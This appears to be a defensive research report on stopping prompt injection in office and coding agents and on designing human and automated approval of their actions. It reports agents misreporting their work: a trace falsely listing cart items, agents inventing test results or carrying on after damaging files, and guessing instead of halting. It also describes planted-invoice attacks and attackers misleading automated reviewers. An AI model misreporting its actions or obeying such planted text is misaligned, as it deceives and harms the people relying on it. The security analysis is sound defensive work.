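On AgentDojo, an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks, while FIDES with its rules switched on carried out none. The result is strong evidence that the enforcement works, but Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An office has to decide which of its sources to trust without knowing where attacks will come from.

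The FIDES evaluation also didn't count attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as planted text that makes it recommend a particular destination. FIDES allows these attacks, although it keeps the recommendation labeled as untrusted, and an interface could display that label. FIDES therefore gives little added protection to a finance employee who asks the agent whether any invoices look suspicious.

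These protections leave more tasks unfinished. In these tests, FIDES refused disallowed actions without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o1 model, the unprotected agent completed 96% of banking tasks and FIDES completed 56%. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. The drop was much smaller for office tasks, from 70% to 65%.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how CaMeL has the model write its whole plan as code, then labels inputs by where they came from and checks each call as the code runs. The plan can't change in response to what the tools return, so CaMeL can't carry out a request to work through a to-do list. Kolluri and colleagues cite drops in task completion of up to 30% on AgentDojo for FIDES and CaMeL.

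*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to limit how far labels spread. Before each action, the system estimates which earlier passages the action depends on and masks the rest, so that an unrelated email doesn't taint a hotel booking. Wrongly masking a passage deprives the agent of information but doesn't let an attack in, because a masked passage can't influence the action. The system asks the user to confirm a call only when it can't establish that the call is safe. Zhong and colleagues report that it stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke a policy, while task completion fell by about 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, its choice of which calls to run without confirmation matched an ideal judge's on all tasks but one.

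In their example of a call that should go to the user, someone asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a website that a stranger wrote. No labelling scheme can make that purchase trustworthy, and forbidding it would stop the agent from doing the job.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how many such confirmations each design needs. Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It tells the planning model what the rules are, so that the model can look for a route that doesn't break them. These are the results with GPT-5:

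| Agent design | When it asks | Confirmations on completed tasks | Tasks completed | Completed with no confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Before every consequential action | 52.0 | 72.3% | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | When a consequential action breaks a label rule | 40.4 | 72.3% | 43.4% |
| FIDES | Same, with untrusted data hidden | 41.3 | 78.9% | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | Same, and the agent plans around the rules | 7.3 | 80.0% | 72.7% |

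Labels alone removed only about a fifth of the confirmation prompts, because after an agent reads one untrusted document, everything that follows is also labelled untrusted. Most of the reduction came from having the agent avoid reading untrusted text when it didn't need to. The result depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 61% of tasks with 24 confirmations, while FIDES completed 56% with eight. Prudentia also costs more to run. On GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 3.9 cents, ten times as much as with the labelled basic agent.

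The count covers only completed tasks and assumes that a person would approve each action correctly. In most of the failed runs, the agent kept trying actions that broke the rules, and a real user would have had to respond to the resulting prompts too.

Prudentia avoids some confirmations by letting the user endorse a whole document. When the agent needs to read an untrusted document, it can ask the user to endorse it once, and the software then treats the contents as trusted. An email with ten errands then takes one confirmation instead of ten. This is reasonable for a to-do list from a colleague, but it would be a mistake for the packaging invoice, because the employee would glance at a normal-looking document and endorse it, which would turn the thief's account number into trusted data.

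### Mismatch with the user's request

A system can also compare each proposed action with what the user asked for. This works best when the model making the comparison is given the request and the action but not the untrusted content, because planted text could otherwise make the action seem justified.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Tool Filter, a defence that Costa and colleagues tested alongside FIDES. Before the agent reads anything, a model removes every tool that the requested task doesn't need. For example, an agent asked to summarise a document would have no payment tool for an attacker to use. With Tool Filter, successful injections fell from 152 to 20.

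Ten of the successful attacks the benchmark recorded against Tool Filter were in banking, probably because many banking tasks need the payment tool, so the filter has to leave it available. The finance employee's assistant has the same problem. The employee asked it to pay the packaging supplier, so a check that compares actions with the request will always approve the payment, though it would catch an attempt to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

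False alarms are common when the request doesn't determine the actions. A user who writes "Deal with the items on my list" authorises whatever is on the list. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its chat tasks. Strictly comparing actions with the request would flag a lot of legitimate work in the banking and chat tasks.

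### An unfamiliar recipient, domain or account

Most thefts of money or data involve sending it to an address the attacker controls, usually one the user has never dealt with. A system can compare the destination of each action with a list of known ones. For payments, it has to compare account numbers, because an invoice altered to redirect payment still shows the familiar supplier's name.

FIDES has a more precise version for messages. Each document carries a list of the people allowed to read it, which for an email is its sender and recipients. When the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. The agent can send data without asking only if every recipient is allowed to read it. For example, it can send a salary spreadsheet to the two managers who already have it, but has to ask before sending it to a third colleague. This rule limits what a hijacked agent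 can give away, but doesn't prevent the hijacking.

A familiarity check raises false alarms about new suppliers, new customers and real changes of bank. These would be rare in an office with stable suppliers but constant for a sales team that writes to strangers all day. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often such a check alone stops real attacks or interrupts honest work.

Attackers can also use a destination the user already trusts. In the scripted workflow that Hossain and colleagues tested, the agent sent raw invoice data to an approved auditor, so checking against a list of known recipients would not have flagged the transfer. An attacker might instead submit a small, genuine invoice, wait for the company to pay it, and send a large one once the account is familiar. A company can reduce the risk from both this tactic and the altered supplier record by treating an account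 as unfamiliar for its first month.

### An injection detector's score

An injection detector examines the text or images that an agent reads and estimates whether they contain an attack. A high score could trigger review of whatever the agent does next. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve detectors, including ensembles, on material from six published attacks against web agents. The strongest single text detector, PromptArmor, prompts GPT-4o to judge whether a passage contains malicious instructions. The text ensemble flags a passage if any of its five detectors does.

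| Planted text | Flagged by PromptArmor | Flagged by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Web page text with open instructions (two attacks) | 92% and 96% | 100% and 98% |
| Comments and issue reports | 61% | 61% |
| Emails and messages | 55% | 71% |
| Image captions with open instructions | 40% | 40% |
| Pop-ups | 1% | 1% |
| Image captions without open instructions | 0% | 8% |
| Web page text without open instructions | 0% | 0% |

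Detectors are more likely to miss planted text that contains no explicit instructions. When Liu and colleagues removed the explicit instructions from planted comments but kept their purpose, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (Their main results give 61% for what appear to be the same comments, so the size of the drop is uncertain.) The packaging invoice contains no instructions to the assistant, so it probably belongs in the bottom rows of the table.

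Lowering the threshold for an alarm doesn't solve this. For the detectors that produce an adjustable score, Liu and colleagues found areas under the curve from 0.52 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

False alarms were rare for single passages. PromptArmor flagged about one in a thousand harmless passages, and the ensemble flagged about 17 in a thousand. But an agent reads whole pages, and each passage on a page is another chance for a false alarm. The ensemble wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments, and pages in the benchmark had 6.7 comments on average, so Liu and colleagues estimate that it would flag about 15% of harmless pages (1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717). At its 3.5% false-alarm rate for emails, the ensemble would flag about 69 of the finance office's 1,996 legitimate invoices, and it might well flag none of the four illegitimate ones.

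Detectors can catch attacks in a screenshot of a page that they miss in its text. GPT-4o detected 75% of the malicious pop-ups from a screenshot, while PromptArmor, which runs on the same model, detected only 1% from their text. An ensemble of image detectors caught more of the pop-ups than GPT-4o but also flagged 17% of harmless screenshots.

Several of these detectors use old models, and newer ones may do better on the same material. But Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers got past a dozen defences that rely on a model's judgement by adapting to each one. An alarm is therefore some evidence of an attack, particularly since false alarms are fairly rare, but the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence that the input is safe.

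### A risky combination of steps

An agent can steal data through steps that are each normal on their own, such as reading a payroll file, compressing a folder, and emailing the archive. To catch this, a system has to track what data each step touched. The usual method is to attach a sensitivity label that follows the data, so the archive inherits the payroll file's label and the email tool blocks it from being sent outside the organization.

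OpenAI's Safe Url check in ChatGPT detects when a link or another transmission would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and lets them decide whether to send it, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

A cruder method is to decide based on what the agent can do. Under the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a clean context partway through, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide some other reliable check.

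The invoice assistant has all three properties because it reads emails from strangers, can see the company's accounts and can make payments. Under this rule a person should supervise it, which is sensible but doesn't tell the employee which of the 2,000 payments to review. If the rule were used to decide when to ask for confirmation, it would behave much like the labelled basic agent in Kolluri and colleagues' table. That agent asks about most consequential actions once it has read anything untrusted, and it eliminated only a fifth of the confirmations.

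The rule works better as a design test. A company could split the assistant into one agent that reads the mailbox and fills in a form, and another that makes payments from the form without access to the emails. Each agent has fewer powers, but the account number still passes from the first to the second, so the form needs a provenance label or a check against the supplier record.

Two properties can also be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' posts and can publish its own, but has no private data, can still publish something its user would be ashamed of. Starting a new session with a clean context removes the attacker's influence only if the attacker hasn't already changed something that session will read.

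### The agent's own uncertainty

An agent can stop and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. This catches confusion that labels don't detect. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow rules don't protect against a model that misunderstands its task. For example, if two suppliers have nearly the same name, the agent may pay the wrong one even if all the data it used is trusted.

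Models don't always detect their own uncertainty or act on it. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift with the payment descriptions hidden. It was instructed not to make assumptions and to halt if it needed to see hidden data. Instead, it guessed that the gift was the only payment dated January 1 and reported that amount, which was correct. In another task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It classified a large transaction as suspicious without reading what it was for.

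An attack makes this signal even less reliable. A hijacked agent may report no doubt about the new account number because the invoice includes an explanation for it. If the agent's stated confidence could cancel a prompt, an attacker would only have to write convincingly. In Prudentia, the agent can choose whether to request an endorsement, but fixed rules determine whether an action needs approval, so planted text can't remove that requirement. Systems should therefore use an agent's stated confidence only to add prompts when it is low, never to remove them.

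Nobody seems to have measured how many extra prompts such doubts would produce, or how many of them would be worth a person's time.

### Reusing an approval within set bounds

Even when a trigger fires correctly, a person can end up answering the same question forty times. Most products offer an "always allow" option, which usually covers every later use of the tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes approvals with limits, in a system called ConLeash.

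ConLeash describes each action by four things: what it reads from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects it has, such as reading, writing or deleting. When a user approves an action, the system offers several scopes, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. A later action runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approved limits on all four. An agent with permission to search the sales folder can keep searching it, but a search of the home directory triggers a new prompt.

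Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary tool-level prompts in a study of 16 AI agent users. Thirteen said they normally chose "always allow" just to stop the prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Participants gave a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13% under the ordinary prompts, and ConLeash ran 42% of actions under an earlier approval. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. These results show that people like limited permissions and will use them, but not that people refused more harmful actions when a new prompt appeared.

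A second test used 50 recorded sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 actions, 291 went beyond what the user had previously approved, and ConLeash flagged 278 of them. The researchers labelled the 291 actions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Crossing a boundary isn't necessarily an attack or even a mistake, since a developer crosses one by moving to another project. If all 291 had led to prompts, the developers would have had to answer about one for every five actions.

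ConLeash also depends on a language model to translate each action into its four-part description, and inconsistent descriptions caused some unnecessary prompts in testing. It can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", which would be useful for approvals that people give mid-task and then forget.

The limits on a standing approval have to include whatever an attacker would change. "Always allow payments to the packaging supplier" would also allow a payment that an attacker has redirected to another account. Limiting the approval to payments of up to 5,000 dollars to the account now on file would exclude that payment, as long as a change to the file cancels the approval.

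### A decision table

The table below combines the signals. A "trusted" source is one that outsiders can't write to, and a "key field" is an argument that determines who receives money or data, or how much. If several rows apply, blocking takes priority over escalating, and escalating takes priority over running the action. As an exception, if the user has explicitly told the agent to follow a document, the actions in it count as part of the user's request, but a person still reviews any that are consequential.

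| Situation | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed action that sends nothing out and changes no record that later actions use | Run | Judgement, given the cost of excess prompts |
| Consequential action; the decision and all key fields come from trusted sources | Run, up to a spending limit | Evidence: label rules stopped every counted AgentDojo injection. The limit is judgement |
| Untrusted content influenced the decision to take a consequential action | Escalate | Evidence that software can identify these actions; judgement that a person will decide them well |
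| Untrusted value in a key field, but it matches a long-standing trusted record | Run, using the recorded value | Judgement |
| Untrusted value in a key field, and the record differs, is missing or changed recently | Escalate | Judgement: the FIDES payment test did not check arguments |
| Untrusted content supplies a change to a record that later actions rely on | Escalate | Judgement |
| Private data would go to someone not entitled to read it, and the user didn't name that person | Block | Benchmark evidence for the rule on readers; judgement for blocking outright |
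| Action outside the user's request, after the agent has read untrusted content | Block | Partial evidence: Tool Filter cut successful injections from 152 to 20 |
| Action outside the user's request, with no untrusted content read | Escalate | Judgement |
| Detector flags something the agent read, and a consequential action follows | Escalate, even under an earlier approval | Partial evidence: few false alarms per passage, more per page |
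| Detector flags nothing | No change to the decision | Evidence: detectors missed nearly all attacks without open instructions |
| Action stays within an earlier approval's limits on source, recipient, amount and effect | Run | Evidence that people use such approvals; none that they catch more attacks |
| Agent reports that it is unsure | Escalate | Judgement |
| Agent reports that it is confident | No change to the decision | Judgement: planted text can produce confidence |

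## What to show the reviewer

Suppose a coding agent asks permission to run "cargo build", the usual command for compiling a Rust program. One of the project's outside packages is malicious, and building it runs a script that reads the developer's private login key and edits their shell settings. The permission prompt shows only the command, so even a careful developer would probably approve it.

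*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies 105 file-damage reports in which user review played a part. In 31 of them, the prompts gave users too little information to make a judgment.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Showing more of the command doesn't necessarily help. In one case, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex requests permission to run a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The script changes "hello" to "replaced" in one file, and a description of that change would fit on a single line.

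The researchers built a file system called YoloFS that can show such effects. It lets a command run but holds back every change to the user's files, then lists what the command created, changed or deleted. The user accepts or discards the changes at the end of the session. Nobody can undo reading a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads one, and the prompt names the file instead of the command.

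In a test with 11 ordinary-looking commands that had hidden destructive effects, the agent saw the list of changes and reversed the damage in eight cases, but accepted the changes in the other three. In one of these, a deployment script had copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. A user could still have discarded those changes, but no people took part in the test, so we don't know whether anyone would have.

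This approach works for files because the software can withhold the changes. Emails and bank transfers take effect outside the computer, so the prompt has to show beforehand who will receive what.

### What people miss in an agent's trace

Many agents also display a trace, a running record of their plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work from its trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft.

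In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the existing trace. The finished work was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium prices. Many of the errors were small and easy to miss. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when only two were there, and the participant believed the trace.

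For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited explanation, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. They reviewed different tasks with each design, so the designs may not explain the differences. Several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The steps behind the redirected payment would also look reasonable, since the agent is supposed to read an invoice, match it to an order and pay it.

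The third study tested an interface that linked each item on the checklist to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. When participants correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct decisions out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers either way, and that the small gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers.

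The new interface also made people's confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 out of 7 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8. Each condition had only 11 wrongly accepted answers, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that the redesign made participants less doubtful of the wrong answers they accepted.

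The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and checked off a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. A safer design would reserve check marks for facts that the software has confirmed independently and label everything else as the agent's report.

### When permitted steps produce a forbidden result

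A prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. The request to send report.csv to the auditor, for example, did not show that the file held raw invoice rows instead of the summary totals the user had allowed. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, because the reviewer can see the violation only by connecting the action with earlier steps.

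Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. Above the approval buttons, the reviewer can read that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and can open the recorded events behind that statement. The display doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

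Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces, each used by 20 volunteers. The chronological log contained the same facts as the ledger, so comparing the two separates the benefit of organising the information from the benefit of having it.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
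| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, user's restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the missing information. The gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious actions with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either format. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

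The signal detection formulas used earlier give a d' of about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the ledger, while c falls from 0.75 to 0.19. People became better at telling malicious actions from legitimate ones, but also more willing to refuse. The lower threshold accounts for roughly two thirds of the additional malicious actions they stopped. If the finance employee used the ledger for every payment, they would refuse about 280 legitimate payments a month at the study's rates, compared with about 170 using the short description, and spend 18 hours deciding instead of nine. Using the ledger only for 20 payments selected by a good trigger would take about 11 minutes.

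The ledger also depends on a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions and five of 120 legitimate ones. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 60 against adapted attacks and 51 when some of its records were missing. If the monitor misses a connection, the reviewer's summary omits the fact that matters without signaling any doubt. The volunteers always saw correct summaries, so the study didn't test whether they would notice such an omission. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this, and their design displays missing evidence as a gap instead of treating it as safe.

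### Two versions of the invoice prompt

For the packaging invoice, a minimal prompt might look like this:

> **Pay the packaging supplier $4,800?**
>
> Allow / Deny

The employee knows the supplier and the amount is right, so there is no reason to deny it. A more useful prompt would include the evidence that the invoice itself can't provide:

> **Pay the packaging supplier $4,800 to a new account ending 7731?**
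>
> **Source of account number:** emailed invoice, written outside the company
>
> **Supplier record:** account ending 2208, last changed three years ago. **Does not match.**
>
> **To verify:** call the supplier at the phone number in the supplier record. Do not reply to the email or use contact details from the invoice.
>
> Hold payment and verify / Pay the account on record / Deny

The instruction not to reply matters because the attacker has access to the supplier's email and could confirm the change. The phone number must come from a record that the attacker couldn't have edited. An agent may already have changed the supplier record after reading planted text, so the prompt should also show when the record last changed and where the change came from.

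The extra buttons let the employee do something other than approve or refuse. Some Magentic-UI participants asked for such an option, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also suggests letting people choose among alternatives. The employee can't approve the new account until they have recorded the result of the call.

Nobody has tested this prompt, but the time it would take is fairly easy to estimate. At five minutes per call, verifying the month's 20 invoices with mismatched bank details takes an hour and 40 minutes. All but 20 minutes of that would go to suppliers who really had changed banks. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend for a chance to stop four thefts of this size.

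### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The longer prompt leaves out the agent's reason for using the new account. If the employee asked, the agent would probably say that the supplier had changed banks. That might be a sincere report of what it had read, but the information came from the thief.

Whether an explanation is useful evidence depends on how much more likely the agent would be to give it for a legitimate payment than for a redirected one. Bayes' rule expresses this as:

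odds of theft afterwards = odds of theft before × P(explanation | theft) / P(explanation | legitimate payment)

Four of the 20 mismatched invoices are thefts, so each has a 20% chance of being one before the agent explains anything. The agent would give the same explanation for all 20, so the explanation is almost certain to appear whether or not the invoice is a theft, and the chance remains 20%. A phone call to the supplier is much better evidence, because a supplier who changed banks will confirm the change and one whose email was hacked will not.

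Agents also give unreliable accounts without an attacker's help. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 11% of them, it made false claims, such as invented test results. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

The agent's explanation can still help a reviewer decide what to check. For example, "The invoice gives new bank details" is a claim the employee can verify. But the prompt should label the explanation as the agent's and keep it separate from facts that the software recorded. In the ledger design, the monitor never reads the agent's account of its own actions.

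### Why approval of a plan goes stale

A plan can't include what the agent hasn't read yet, but reviewers may rely on the plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

The aquarium task shows why that is risky. A plan to compare annual passes with daily tickets looked complete, but the agent later had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, which affected the price. It assumed they didn't, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many such assumptions arise at moments nobody can predict during planning.

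Editing the plan may not solve this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan and then followed its execution step by step. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that, in this study, involving users in planning didn't lead to appropriate trust. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its performance is out of date, but the finding about people may still apply.

Approving individual steps has different blind spots, as the invoice task shows:

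| When the employee reviews | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent opens the invoices | The planned task and the tools it needs | Account numbers and anything else the agent has yet to read |
| Before each payment | The exact account and amount | Earlier steps and the source of the account number, unless the prompt includes them |
| After the agent prepares all payments but before the bank sends them | Patterns, such as two suppliers with the same new account | Harm already done, such as private data sent to a stranger |

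Approval of a plan should therefore cover only what was known at the time. The employee can approve paying this week's invoices to the accounts already on record. If an invoice then lists a different account, the approval no longer covers that payment, and the software should ask again. It should also highlight what has changed since the employee approved the plan, as some Magentic-UI participants requested.

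Permissions can also outlast the circumstances in which people granted them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. They also tested commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, reopening an old session restored the folder access the user had granted, and they found no way to revoke that access within the app.

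### Binding approval to the exact action

The action shown to the reviewer must be exactly the action the software executes. The software should build the approval prompt from the tool call itself, not from the agent's description of it. It should also save the approved details and compare them with the call just before executing it. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that approval displays can be falsified, so that the executed action differs from the one the user approved.

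An approval should expire if a detail of the approved action changes. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves a machinery purchase after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent reads a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the shipping address. The scan still proves who approved the purchase, but the employee never agreed to the new quantity or address.

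For a payment, a change to the payee, account or amount should cancel the approval. For an attachment, the approval has to cover the contents as well as the name, because report.csv could change after the reviewer has opened it. Tsipursky would cancel only after material changes, which avoids a new prompt for every corrected typo. But someone has to decide which changes are material, and a mistake could let an attacker alter an action after it has been approved. It is safer to treat every field as material by default and exempt only those that are clearly harmless.

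An approval should also work only once and for a limited time. Tsipursky suggests that five minutes may be enough for a narrowly defined action. The time limit should start when the employee approves, not when the prompt appears, so that employees have time to phone the supplier before deciding. Standing approvals can't be limited to a single use, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that riskier operations either require regular reconfirmation or be excluded from standing approval.

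### Asking reviewers for their reasons

Some designs deliberately make approval slower. Mitchell and colleagues propose "reasoning probes", short questions that the reviewer answers at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor their judgement.

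There is some reason to expect this to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses slow, deliberate thinking in connection with ways to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. But Mitchell and colleagues made their proposal in a position paper and didn't test it on people reviewing agents. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Users who dislike the prompts might turn them off.

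The time this takes depends mostly on how often the question appears. If an answer takes 30 seconds, asking about all 2,000 payments would add nearly 17 hours a month, and the employee would probably be pasting the same sentence by the hundredth payment. Asking only about the 20 mismatched accounts would add ten minutes.

The wording of the question matters too. An employee asked "Why are you approving this?" may answer that the invoice matches the order, which is true of the redirected payment. It is better to ask what assumption the approval rests on, because the answer is that the supplier really changed banks, and the employee may realise that nobody has checked. Better still, the prompt could ask whom the employee spoke to and which phone number they used, because they can't answer that honestly without making the call.

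Having the reviewer record a view in advance is less useful for the invoice, because the software can compare the two account numbers itself. It is more useful when there is no stored record to check against, such as when a manager ranks job candidates before seeing the agent's choice.

Written reasons can also help an investigator later. AWS recommends logging each decision with who made it, why and when. Even a careless answer would show what the employee had relied on, though by then the money might be gone. For routine payments, that benefit alone is unlikely to justify the extra 17 hours.

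## Dividing the work between people and automated reviewers

Few people could carefully review detailed prompts for 2,000 payments a month. Coding agents raise the same problem, and their developers increasingly let a model answer most permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar option called Auto-review.

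### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. In the design Anthropic described in March, a probe scans each tool result, such as a web page or a file, before the agent sees it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the agent still reads it, but the probe attaches a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request.

When the agent proposes an action, auto mode first checks whether the action needs review. Tools that can't change anything and actions allowed by a user's narrow standing rules run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode ignores very broad standing rules, such as permission to run anything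 in Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier directly. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address. That instruction isn't in the classifier's input, but the tool call to upload the passwords is, and the user didn't ask for that upload, which is enough reason to block it.

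With this design, the classifier can't trace where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A similar classifier would have the same problem with the packaging invoice. Its input would include the request to pay the week's invoices and the payment to a supplier, but not the source of the account number.

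The default policy has more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security settings and pushing changes past a review. A clear request from the user can authorise many of these actions. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

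When an automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals, which helps only if someone is there to respond. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when a scheduled run on Anthropic's cloud reaches the limit, a prompt waits in the session until someone opens it.

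A team can also require a person's approval for particular actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that rules to deny an action, or to ask about it, apply before the classifier does. An "ask" rule therefore requires that approval even when the classifier would have allowed the action.

### How Auto-review differs

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval to go beyond those limits, but actions within them are not reviewed. With Auto-review switched on, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, answers the approval requests. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, stresses that this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox's limits.

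Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer sees tool outputs, along with the user's messages and the agent's visible updates. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. The extra information might let it detect that an account number came from an emailed invoice. But it would also read the note explaining the change of bank, so the same lie could mislead both the agent and its reviewer.

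If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex must find a materially safer route or ask the user, and may not use a workaround to reach the same result. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, end the turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

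*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

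These counts show how much time the arrangement saves, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. OpenAI tested the reviewer's accuracy mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overreached. It refused 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. They also report that attackers in their own exercises misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to ever offer guarantees.

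### What Anthropic's tests found

Most of the published evidence for auto mode comes from tests that Anthropic ran, arranged or paid for. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The comparison with tired people is convincing on that point. But the commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, so the classifier may block a smaller share of carefully disguised attacks.

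Anthropic also compared the two modes in the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval.

The comparison is hard to interpret because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic gives no counts that would rule this out. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who turned it on may have been doing different work.

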